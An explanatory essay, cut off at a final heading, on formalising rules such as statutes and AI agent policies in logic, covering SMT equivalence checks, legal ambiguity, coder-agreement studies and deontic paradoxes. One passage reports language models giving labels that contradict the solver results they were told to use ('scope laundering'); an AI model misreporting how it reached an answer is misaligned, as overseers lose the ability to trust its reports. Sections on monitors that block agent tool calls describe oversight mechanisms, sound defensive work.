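# Translating rules between natural language and formal logic: accuracy and round-trip fidelity

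## Norms in words and norms in logic

Formalisation is the translation of rules from ordinary language into a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and meaning, so that a computer program can reason with them. Back-translation turns a formal rule into a sentence that people can read. Computer scientists have formalised statutes since at least the 1980s and, more recently, the policies of companies that deploy AI agents. These agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools, for instance to look up a booking, issue a refund or send a customer's record to a third party. An agent's policy usually exists only as prose. Any logical guarantee about the agent's conduct applies to a formal version of that prose, so it depends on the accuracy of the translation.

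### Norms and their modalities

A norm is a rule about what someone must, must not or may do. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), a volume on norms in groups of software agents, treats norms as regulating the dealings between an individual and a society. On this view, an individual alone in an environment can have habits but no norms. Norms also do not constrain anyone physically. A sign that forbids entry, unlike a locked door, leaves people able to walk in. Designers of agent systems took an interest in norms for much the same reason as legislators. They want the system as a whole to have certain properties, although each agent acts on its own.

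An action's deontic modality is the status a norm gives it, which may be obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Any one of these notions can define the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from obligation. If OB p means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ means "not", then p is forbidden when OB ¬p holds (there is an obligation that p not happen) and permitted when ¬OB ¬p holds (there is no such obligation). Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, as long as obligations never conflict. An analogy with necessity inspired much of this logic, but it fails in one respect. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but someone obliged to return a friend's car by noon might not do so.

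Many norms combine modalities, typically a prohibition with a permission as its exception. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) give a traffic rule as an example in *Explainability by design*. Drivers are obliged not to make a U-turn at a traffic light, but a sign that allows U-turns permits them to make one.

The worked example for everything that follows is an invented rule of the same kind:

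> An agent must not disclose a customer's record unless the customer has consented or a court has ordered it. If it discloses a record, it must notify the customer within 24 hours.

The first sentence is a prohibition with two exceptions, and the second is an obligation with a deadline. The wording is less clear than it looks, as the next section explains, but it is clear enough for a first translation.

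### What makes a rule formal

A formal rule belongs to a language whose grammar settles which strings of symbols count as formulas, and whose semantics settles, for every possible situation, whether a formula is true or false. A program can then work out consequences without any judgement about what the author probably meant. In such a language the first sentence of the example becomes:

disclose → (consent ∨ order)

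In English, the formula says "If the agent discloses the record, then the customer has consented or a court has ordered the disclosure." The arrow means "if … then", and ∨ means "or", including the case where both hold. The formula has no symbol for "must not". It describes conduct that complies, and people who use it as a norm treat any situation that makes it false as a breach. Deontic logics have separate symbols for obligation and permission, which makes them more complex.

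The words "disclose", "consent" and "order" are predicates here, which are names for properties or relations. In a fuller version they would take arguments, so that consent(c, r) would mean that customer c has consented to the disclosure of record r. The short version omits the arguments because it concerns one customer and one record. A predicate is only a label in the program, and the program's results would be the same if "consent" were renamed "p7" throughout. To connect the label to actual consent, a person or model has to read and apply a description of the predicate.

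These labels and their descriptions make up the schema, the fixed list of predicates, types and constants that formal rules may use. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that checks language model output against formal rules, shows a small schema. Each entry has a name, a type and a description. For example, "tenureMonths" is a whole number described as the number of months an employee has worked. AWS calls the descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. Schemas for statutes get much larger. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett needed close to 200 predicates for rules from Texas statutes on traffic and wildlife in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). They sketched the schemas by hand, had a language model extend them and then corrected the result.

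Without a fixed list of predicate names, translators invent their own. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models formalise an Australian code on complaints to telephone companies. The human experts had used one predicate, "resolvable15Days", throughout, but most of the models used "resolveIn15Days" in one place and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A reasoning program treats these as unrelated predicates, so it does not connect a rule that uses one to a rule that uses the other.

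The fixed list is harder to draw up for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that guarantees of enforcement usually assume a well-defined set of actions, such as the calls a program can make to an operating system. An agent that combines tools as it goes and visits arbitrary web addresses has no such set.

### What agent systems do with formal rules

The simpler alternative is to leave the policy in prose and have a second language model judge each action against it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this is easy to deploy, but the verdicts are probabilistic and carry no formal guarantee. The paper's own system uses formal rules both for planning and for blocking actions.

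Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier checks whether every possible run of the plan satisfies the rules. One rule, from a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, is that before the agent cancels a reservation, it must check that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. The formal version requires, roughly, that for every call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call about the same reservation checked for flights already taken and found none. He and colleagues show a sensible-looking plan that looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels. The verifier rejects this plan before it runs because it skips the check for past flights.

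Agents do not always follow their plans, so a monitor applies the same formulas while the agent works. It adds each proposed call to the calls already made and blocks it if the resulting sequence would break a rule. Across 207 tasks and four language models, He and colleagues recorded no violations, while the best comparison system complied in at most 93% of cases. They measured compliance with the formulas, which they had checked by hand against the policy, clause by clause. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gate that allows or blocks each call within microseconds. It relies only on facts from tool results and from what the user has written, never on the model's claims.

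Formal rules also help to monitor a whole run and explain a verdict. *VIGIL* (2026), which covers agents that load ready-made skills, turns each decision into a single query to a solver. If the run breaks a policy, the solver returns a set of statements that cannot all be true, which identifies the events at fault. For the example rule, the set might contain a disclosure at nine on Monday and the absence of any notice by nine on Tuesday. The AWS product, on general release since August 2025, also explains why a model's answer is correct or incorrect. AWS says developers can feed these explanations back to the model to guide its next attempt.

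### Testing whether two formulas are equivalent

Two people who formalise the same sentence will often write different formulas. A program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can determine whether the difference matters. It decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If some assignment of values makes them all true, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) and can supply the assignment. Otherwise, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable).

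To test whether two formulas are equivalent, a solver can search for an assignment of values that makes one true and the other false. UNSAT means no such assignment exists, so the formulas are equivalent. SAT means they differ, and the assignment the solver returns is a concrete case where they do.

Suppose a second translator renders the first sentence of the example as (¬consent ∧ ¬order) → ¬disclose, where ∧ is "and". In words, this is "If the customer has not consented and no court has ordered it, the agent does not disclose." The solver returns UNSAT because the two formulas, though written differently, rule out the same conduct. A third translator writes disclose → (consent ∧ order). Now the solver returns SAT and might give a case in which the agent discloses with the customer's consent but without a court order. The original formula allows that disclosure, but the new one forbids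 it.

With three predicates there are only eight situations, so a reader can confirm this by hand. In the four where the agent discloses nothing, both formulas are true. The other four are these:

| The agent discloses, and there is … | disclose → (consent ∨ order) | disclose → (consent ∧ order) |
|---|---|---|
| consent and a court order | true | true |
| consent only | true | false |
| a court order only | true | false |
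| neither | false | false |

Such a table doesn't help with the second sentence of the rule, because the time between disclosure and notice can take any value. The solver handles such values with its "theories", which are built-in knowledge about numbers and other kinds of data. Let d be the number of hours between disclosure and notice. If one translator writes d ≤ 24 and another writes d < 24, the solver finds that the two differ when notice comes after exactly 24 hours.

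*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) explains the standard method, which alternates between two components. To prove that notice within 24 hours is always also notice within 48, the solver looks for a counterexample, a notice time d in hours for which d ≤ 24 is true and d ≤ 48 is false. It first replaces the two inequalities with true-or-false variables, p and q, and finds that "p true, q false" is logically consistent. The arithmetic component then rejects this combination, since no number is at most 24 but above 48. The solver adds that finding as a new formula, "not p, or q", and searches again. No combination now satisfies all the formulas, so the solver returns UNSAT, which proves the claim. The method is fast for rules of ordinary size. When Amrollahi and colleagues ran such comparisons on 227 statutory rules, each query took less than a second.

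### Faithful translation

The solver can compare two formulas, but it cannot compare a formula with an English sentence, which is what checking a translation requires. A translation is faithful if it neither adds to the meaning of the original nor loses any of it. This standard applies to both formalisations and back-translations.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the text of an access-control policy and its formal version must allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. But nobody can check this directly, because the text may be ambiguous, and an ambiguous text doesn't determine a single set of decisions to compare with the formal policy's.

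*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists ways a language model can fail the standard when it translates instructions into Datalog, a simple language of if-then rules. The model may omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misrepresent a condition. In the example, omitting the court order would give disclose → consent, and an agent following that formula would refuse a court order to disclose unless it also had consent. Changing "or" to "and", as in the table above, misrepresents a condition. Whatever the mistake, the enforcement system applies the formula it is given, so it can't restore a condition lost in translation. A popular way around the solver's limitation is to translate the formula back into words and then into logic again, which yields two formulas to compare. A later section discusses how much their agreement proves.

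### From hand translation to language models

The best-known early formalisation of a statute is that of the British Nationality Act 1981, which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated into the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules. The act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. In compact notation, the half about citizen parents comes out as:

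citizen(x) if born_in_UK(x), born_on(x, y), y ≥ commencement, parent(z, x), citizen_on(z, y)

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. She produced about 500 rules, and by that December about 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. A user could ask whether a given person was a citizen on a given date, and could type "why" to see the reason for a question or "how" to see the derivation of an answer. The group also suggested that an airline might treat its rules on refunds and changed reservations in the same way, and He and colleagues did something similar forty years later.

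Sergot and colleagues worked by trial and error. They revised the rule above when they reached the act's third subsection, which depends on the provision under which someone is or is not a citizen, so the conclusion had to record both a date and a section number. Later, a provision on children whose parents marry after the birth meant that being a parent also had to be tied to a date, and every rule that mentioned parents needed changing. By their own account, once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely luck whether an amendment was easy. They defended this way of working by arguing that one can derive a program rigorously from a specification but cannot justify the specification itself with comparable rigor, which remains the basic difficulty with faithfulness.

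Translation by hand is also slow. Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence from many large projects that an experienced coder manages 4 to 5 pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. In a study by Cristani and colleagues, fourteen people, some of them lawyers, each encoded seven Italian legal texts. They averaged about four seconds per character, or roughly two hours for a standard page of 1,800 characters, with a range from 54 minutes to almost three hours. At this rate the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours to encode. Finding, encoding and running test cases would raise the estimate to 2,813 hours, or about 23 months of one person's work. Later changes to the Code would require further work.

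Researchers therefore tried to automate the translation, and from about 2011 they built parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a legal sentence and assemble a rule from its parts. Horner and colleagues, one of whom had worked on these systems, recall reasonable results, but the parsers needed many rounds of adjustment, depended on the exact format of the text and saved little time overall. Systems that learned from examples did worse because they had too little training data. Language models removed the need for both the hand-built grammar and the large training set. With written instructions and three worked examples, OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, fully reproduced 36 of the 52 rules (69%) that experts had written for part of the Australian code. An earlier parser had reproduced 67% on the same part, but its developers counted the experts' rules differently, so the comparison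 is rough.

Newer models do more of the drafting, and human work has shifted to checking. He et al. had a language model draft the rules, then inspected them by hand and added those that were missing. *NOMOS* examines the defects in such drafts and concludes that rules extracted by a language model are not safe to enforce as they stand.

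## What the text of a rule leaves undecided

The second sentence of the example rule leaves a point open: "If it discloses a record, it must notify the customer within 24 hours." This duty may apply to every disclosure. It may also apply only to disclosures that the first sentence forbids, as a way of limiting the damage once the agent has broken the rule. If "notify" means that the customer gets notice within 24 hours, the two readings are:

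disclose → notify

(disclose ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬order) → notify

If the agent discloses a record with the customer's consent but sends no notice, the disclosure is a breach under the upper formula and lawful under the lower one. An SMT solver will return a case like this to show that the formulas differ, but it cannot determine which one the author meant.

A lawyer could argue for either. The sentence has no qualification, so "a record" should cover any record. But it comes straight after a prohibition, where "if it discloses" could easily introduce what to do when someone breaks the prohibition. The probable purpose of the rule suggests yet another reading. Customers who consented already expect the disclosure, while customers whose records a court demanded may know nothing about it, so perhaps the agent owes notice whenever it discloses without consent. The readings give different verdicts on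 the duty to notify:

| The agent discloses, sends no notice, and there is … | Duty covers every disclosure | Duty covers disclosures without consent | Duty covers only forbidden disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| consent only | breach | no breach | no breach |
| a court order only | breach | breach | no breach |
| neither | breach | breach | breach |

Whoever formalises the rule has to choose one reading. A translator who joins the three formulas with "or" has chosen the narrowest, perhaps without noticing. An agent that meets a wider duty to notify also meets the narrower ones, so the combined formula is equivalent to the narrowest reading.

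### Ambiguous structure

Lawyers studied this problem long before they wrote rules for computers. Allen argued in *Symbolic Logic* (1957) that much of the litigation over statutes, contracts and wills arises because drafters did not make their meaning clear. He accepted that drafters are sometimes ambiguous on purpose, but he wanted to remove accidental ambiguity, and he found much of it in the small words that connect the parts of a sentence.

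A statute that grants a right if some condition holds may or may not mean that the right exists only then. Courts sometimes read "if" as "if and only if", on the principle that naming one route to a right excludes the others, and sometimes they refuse to. Allen's example was section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, a model law for American states. It lets a seller cancel a sale if the goods are still undelivered, the buyer has backed out or otherwise defaulted, and the seller gives notice. For each of these three conditions, a court could hold either that the seller cannot cancel without it or that other routes remain open, so the sentence has 2³ = 8 possible readings. Allen preferred the plain "if" after comparing the section with two others in the same act.

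"Or" can be just as troublesome. An English testator left money for "charitable or benevolent" objects to be chosen by his executors. English law let executors choose among charities but not among wider purposes. In 1944 the House of Lords read "or" as marking real alternatives. The executors could then have chosen something benevolent but not charitable, so the bequest failed. It would have survived if the court had read "or" as "and" or as "that is to say".

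A third kind of ambiguity concerns which words a phrase modifies. The Uniform Sales Act gives an unpaid seller a lien on the goods or a right to retain them "while he is in possession of them", and the final phrase may limit both the lien and the right to retain, or only the right to retain. Allen compared such sentences to 4 + 3 × 2, which equals 10 or 14 depending on where the brackets go.

The example rule has some of the same defects. Its "unless" may mean that consent makes a disclosure permissible, or only that consent removes this one objection and leaves others in place, such as a separate rule on children's records. The formula disclose → (consent ∨ order) does not settle this, because it only rules out disclosure without consent or an order. The pronouns are also ambiguous. The "it" in "If it discloses a record" could grammatically refer to the court mentioned at the end of the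 first sentence. Readers overlook this because they know from outside the text who holds the records.

Allen's remedy was a notation halfway between prose and logic, with separate symbols for each sense of "if" and "or". Drafters who wanted to stay ambiguous could still use the ordinary lower-case words. They don't have that option when writing formulas for a solver. In later work with a co-author, Allen observed that legal drafters use definitions almost entirely to control vague terms and seldom to settle logical structure.

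### Vague terms

Definitions do not remove all vagueness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called what remains "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or a child's electric toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart thought such unclear cases were unavoidable because people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts.

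In the example, it is unclear whether a box the customer ticked three years ago when opening the account counts as consent to this disclosure. It is also unclear whether moving the record to a contractor's server is a disclosure, or whether an e-mail that lands in a spam folder notifies anyone. In the formal rule, "consent" must be true or false in each case, so the doubt moves into the description of the predicate, and the person or model that assigns the value has to resolve it.

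An encoder can try to settle an undefined term by writing a precise test into the rule, for instance that consent means a signed form less than a year old. The test is easy to apply, but it adds a rule that the source text does not contain.

### Unstated assumptions and cross-references

A rule's meaning depends partly on text elsewhere in the same document or in another one. The United States Code defines "child" several dozen times, as Escher, Bilik and colleagues noted in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), because inheritance law deals with kinship and alcohol law with age. An encoder who looks up the word without checking which definition governs the passage may use the wrong one.

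Other parts of a rule's meaning are missing from its text. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) works through a section of Australia's Copyright Act which provides that copyright "is the exclusive right" to do things such as reproduce a work. The sentence does not name the holder of the right, and the encoding has to add the copyright owner, a permission for that owner and a prohibition on everyone else. The section also begins with the words "unless the contrary intention appears", which the encoding turns into a rule that copyright does not exist where a contrary intention appears. Lawyers would more naturally read those words as setting the definition aside where the act uses "copyright" in another sense, which would not affect whether copyright exists.

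### Contracts under strict logic

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) measured how often ordinary legal reading relies on such additions. It started from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements, where each example pairs a contract passage (the premise P) with a claim about it (the hypothesis H). The original labels of "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral" reflected ordinary legal interpretation. The paper replaced this with a solver's standard. P entails H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes P true and H false. P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and every other pair is neutral.

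One contract, for example, lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Under the strict standard, this clause is neutral with respect to the statement that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The statement seems to follow, but the passage does not establish that the agreement states the purpose.

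The stricter standard changed 109 labels: 71 from "entailed" to "neutral", 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral", 18 from "neutral" to one of the other two, and two between "entailed" and "contradicted". The paper gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but its totals for the three labels (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to 500. The total of 500 fits its other figures better. Wang and colleagues later enlarged the set to 610 by adding entailed and contradicted examples, and 295 neutral examples out of 610 gives the 48% that they report for the largest class. If 500 is right, about 22% of the labels changed. The totals also imply that 210 examples were originally labelled "entailed". A third of these became "neutral" because they depended on something the passage did not state.

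Even people trained in formal reasoning do not always agree on whether a text needs an extra assumption. Two annotators who applied the strict standard agreed on 81% of examples. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed on about 49% of examples by chance. They differed mostly over whether a claim was entailed or neutral, especially when sentences were long, and a logician decided those cases.

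Wang and colleagues then tested five language models in four ways. Each model labelled the examples directly, once from the annotators' guidelines and once from a longer, structured prompt. It also translated premise and hypothesis into logic and gave a label on the basis of its own formulas. In the fourth test Z3, a widely used SMT solver, computed the label from the formulas. The percentages of correct labels were:

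| Model | Guidelines only | Structured prompt | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 runs the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 dates from 2026 and the others from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It clearly does for Claude, but the gains for Qwen and Llama are small, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the guidelines alone.

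The solver column is more informative about translation because the solver makes no logical mistakes, so its errors come from the formulas, the code or the labels. The labels follow strict entailment, so a solver with faithful formulas should get nearly all of them right. When the models labelled examples directly, their most common error was to call a neutral claim entailed, which suggests that they filled gaps in the contract with plausible assumptions. With the solver, most models more often called an entailed claim neutral, because the formulas lacked a link that the entailment needed.

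Some formulas contained links that were not in the contract. In one example, the premise required either party to return materials on request, and the hypothesis was that the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The model's formalisation added permissions, further duties of return and clauses about which obligations survive the contract, none of which the premise supports. The model had been prompted to write out the assumptions behind the contract, so it was partly following instructions. But once an assumption is in the formula, the solver treats it like the contract's own terms.

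Faulty code accounts for part of the low scores. Wang and colleagues returned failed programs to the model up to three times for repair. After that, the share of output that was still unusable was 28.7% for Llama, 23.6% for DeepSeek, 15.6% for Qwen, 6.1% for GPT-OSS and zero for Claude. Unusable output counted as a wrong answer, and excluding it would put DeepSeek's solver score at about 59%. The paper calls Claude's 25.5% a code error rate in one place, but in the appendix it is the share of wrong labels, which is consistent with the 74.5% in the table.

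The prompt also told the models to reach their label by running the solver, yet they often answered "entailed" or "contradicted" when the real solver's result was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% without Qwen's unusable output. In only 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model had missed in its own formulas. Claude's score of 83.0% therefore reflects good judgement about contracts more than reliable deduction from the formulas. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to run the solver and accept its lower score.

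### People encoding the same law

Even when a law looks simple, people who write the rules themselves have far more room to differ than Wang's annotators, who only had to pick one of three labels. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti ran an experiment using a speed limit, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, 52 programmers worked separately from a record of one car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. A speed limit does not specify what counts as one offence when a sensor takes readings continuously. According to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to decide whether every reading above the limit was an offence or whether a run of them made up a single one. Police officers with speed guns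 did not have to decide this, because they took only occasional readings.

An Australian experiment in late 2020 measured how closely three legally trained research assistants agreed when they encoded the same sections of the Copyright Act in a deontic logic. In the first week they worked without contact. At the start of the second, they met for two hours to agree on a list of predicates, then encoded a different set of sections. The organisers counted the predicates and rules that each pair of coders shared, as a proportion of the average number in their two files. They repeated the count after standardising spelling, tense and similar details by hand.

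| Average overlap between coders | Week 1, no contact | Week 2, after agreeing on predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Predicates, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures overstate the disagreement because the count compared strings of text, so equivalent rules that were written differently counted as disagreements. Other differences concerned the law. One coder used a single predicate for "research or study" where another separated the two, as an Australian court had done. The act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders recorded them as plain facts instead of obligations. A shared schema evidently helps people use the same names, but helps much less with writing the same rules. The sizes of the effects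 are uncertain because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week.

*An Empirical Evaluation* followed this up with two groups of four people, who encoded much the same sections by a fixed procedure. They built predicates from five sentence patterns, identified the obligations and permissions, worked out the if-then structure, and then wrote the rules. The paper reports a significant improvement over the earlier experiment. But a common procedure can produce agreement without making the result correct, since everyone who follows it may make the same doubtful choice, as with "contrary intention".

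Escher and colleagues studied correctness by giving fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code on debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, and asking each to write a program that questions users and tells them whether the excerpt applies. The excerpt covers debts for fraud, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans, with an exception for loans whose repayment would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

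Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, but only two of the fifteen programs, one from each type of team, advised users correctly on all three kinds of debt. Several computer scientists concluded that people could escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair said this "doesn't seem right" but followed what the words seemed to mean. The law students generally understood the excerpt, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave their partners often left out what the program should do for a user with several debts. Because the law was settled, these errors came from misreading and poor communication.

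The rule leaves "undue hardship" open to interpretation. Most American courts require debtors to show, among other things, that repayment would leave them without a "minimal" standard of living, while some apply a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six copied it into a question and left users to interpret it, two took a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception, so that no student loan qualified. All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity. One team's program referred users to a lawyer, and the other five teams made the standard stricter so that a program could apply it. Many of the law students replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it.

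Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks record their program's output as the official outcome of a case. The teams worked for less than five hours and the participants were mostly students, so experienced developers might avoid many of these errors, but they would still have to decide how to handle the term "undue hardship".

### Clarity and flexibility

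*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers have moved away from treating law as something to transcribe literally into code. Most now accept that encoding a rule involves interpreting it, but they disagree about whether it is good to interpret a rule at that point.

Allen thought it was, because a drafter who must pick a symbol for every "or" cannot leave one ambiguous by accident. He had little doubt that this would have saved the English bequest. An advocate who analyses an existing statute in the same way can list the readings open to a client. *An Empirical Evaluation* also lists reduced ambiguity as a benefit of writing rules as code.

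But encoders get this benefit only if they notice the ambiguity. Allen's notation made it noticeable by offering several symbols for one word. That prompt is missing when someone habitually writes → for "if", or when a language model returns a single formula. The nine teams that overlooked the ambiguity in "undue hardship" did so after spending hours turning it into software. In the finished encoding, a formula based on a guess looks the same as one based on clear wording.

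Critics of encoding argue that ambiguity is often useful because, as Escher and colleagues put it, it leaves room for discretion and for circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. Wang and colleagues link a similar concern about lost flexibility to the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on the European Union's data protection regulation, warn that someone building a formal model may settle a question of legal interpretation before a court has considered it. Lawyers ought to check the model, but few can read the formulas. An encoder also cannot always get a ruling first. Australian courts, for instance, decide only disputes over an existing right or duty, so they could not have advised the copyright coders.

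The best evidence for this worry comes from the five teams that tightened "undue hardship", because each change would deny relief to people who might get it from a judge. Escher and colleagues suspect a general tendency towards harsher rules but leave the question to further research. A precise rule can also be more generous than the standard it replaces, and six teams working on one statute are not enough to show whether harsher or more generous rules are more common.

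Defenders of encoding can reply that a formal rule need not answer every question. The Australian coders put an asterisk in the description of any predicate that called for human interpretation. Wang and colleagues propose a more systematic version. When the solver finds that a text neither entails nor contradicts a claim, it would search for the smallest sets of extra assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. For the example rule, it might report that a disclosure with consent but without notice is a breach only if the duty to notify covers disclosures with consent. They plan this as future work and have not yet tested it with lawyers.

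Allen's distinction between accidental and deliberate ambiguity seems the best guide to which questions an encoder should leave open. Nobody gains from uncertainty about which disclosures require notice, and a company can remove it by rewriting one sentence, once it is clear who has the authority to do so. But the company cannot list in advance every way a customer might give "consent". Leaving that predicate to human judgement keeps the rule flexible but slows the agent down, because a gate that checks each call needs a value for "consent" before it allows the disclosure. In a doubtful case, the agent must wait for a person to decide or treat the doubt as a refusal, which also settles the question, at least for that customer.

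## What each formal language can express

Even if the company behind the example rule removes every ambiguity and decides that the duty to notify covers all disclosures, a careful translator can lose part of the meaning, because the chosen formal language may have no formula for it. To capture the whole rule, the language must express exceptions, a deadline, and a duty that still applies after the agent has broken the prohibition.

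### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logics add a symbol for "must", which the formula disclose → (consent ∨ order) lacks. In *Introduction*, an overview of the field, McNamara and Prakken trace the subject to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The best-known system that grew out of it is standard deontic logic, which shortens the notation of the first section by writing O for obligation, Pp (p is permitted) for ¬O¬p, and Fp (p is prohibited) for O¬p.

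Three of its principles matter here:

- Distribution axiom: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, then so is its "then" part.
- No-conflict axiom: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Consequence rule: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.

The usual semantics for deontic logic evaluates the actual situation against a set of ideal ones, in which every norm is followed. Op ("p is obligatory") is true if p holds in all the ideal situations, and Pp ("p is permitted") is true if p holds in at least one. Since ideal situations contain no breaches, they don't determine what an agent should do after a breach.

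### A duty that arises from a breach

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that show this gap: (1) a man ought to go to help his neighbours; (2) it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; (3) if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming; and (4) he does not go.

The example rule produces the same pattern with one sensible addition, that an agent which discloses nothing must not send a notice of disclosure. Take a customer who has not consented and whose record no court has ordered the agent to disclose. With d for disclosing and n for notifying, the most literal translation is:

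| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent must not disclose the record. | O¬d |
| It must be that if the agent does not disclose, it does not notify. | O(¬d → ¬n) |
| If the agent discloses, it must notify. | d → On |
| The agent discloses. | d |

The English sentences describe an ordinary breach of policy, but the formulas contradict each other. By the distribution axiom, O(¬d → ¬n) and O¬d give O¬n, while d → On and d give On by modus ponens. The agent therefore must notify and must not notify, which the no-conflict axiom rules out. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning with these formulas could derive that any conduct is obligatory.

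Rewriting the duty to notify as O(d → n) gives both conditionals the same form and removes the contradiction, but it also makes the duty redundant. The new formula already follows from O¬d, because d is false in every ideal situation and "if d, then n" is true whenever d is false. A program that deletes redundant rules would therefore delete the duty to notify. O(d → ¬n), a duty to keep the disclosure secret, follows from O¬d for the same reason.

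The other option is to keep d → On and formalize the added sentence as ¬d → O¬n. This formula follows from d alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. But nobody would infer a policy on false alarms from the fact that an agent had disclosed a record.

So each translation makes the sentences either inconsistent or dependent on one another, though in English they are neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians agree that no combination of O and the ordinary "if … then" can represent such duties faithfully. They still disagree about what to use instead. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) prefers the name "Chisholm's problem", since the result is paradoxical only to someone who thinks standard deontic logic is correct.

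Dropping the no-conflict axiom does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that On and O¬n would both still follow, and that in the usual systems a single conflict of this kind makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. A milder defect is the pragmatic oddity. O¬d and On together give O(¬d ∧ n), so the agent ought to disclose nothing and also notify the customer of the disclosure. The version with ¬d → O¬n has this defect too.

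Rules that limit damage cause similar trouble. In James Forrester's 1984 paradox, a man ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. A company might likewise forbid an agent to disclose a record without authority, but require that any such disclosure be made over an encrypted connection. If the agent discloses the record, it must do so over an encrypted connection. Disclosing over an encrypted connection implies disclosing, so by the consequence rule the agent must disclose the record, which contradicts the prohibition.

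### "Or" in duties and permissions

The consequence rule also produces a puzzle that Alf Ross described in 1941. "The letter is mailed" implies "the letter is mailed or burned", so a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. An agent that burns the letter fulfils the derived duty and breaks the original one. This does little harm as long as programs always check conduct against the original duties.

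Permissions that offer a choice are harder to handle. "The agent may send the record to the auditor or the regulator" normally allows either, but in standard deontic logic P(a ∨ r) guarantees only that at least one of the two is permitted. Adding a principle that P(a ∨ r) implies both Pa and Pr would make any one permission imply every other, because Pa already implies P(a ∨ r) for any r. Permission to send a record to the auditor would then imply permission to publish it. The example rule avoids this problem because its "or" is in the condition. "If there is consent or an order, disclosure is permitted" is equivalent to two separate conditional permissions. A translator can treat a free choice the same way, by writing one permission for each option.

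### Conditional obligation

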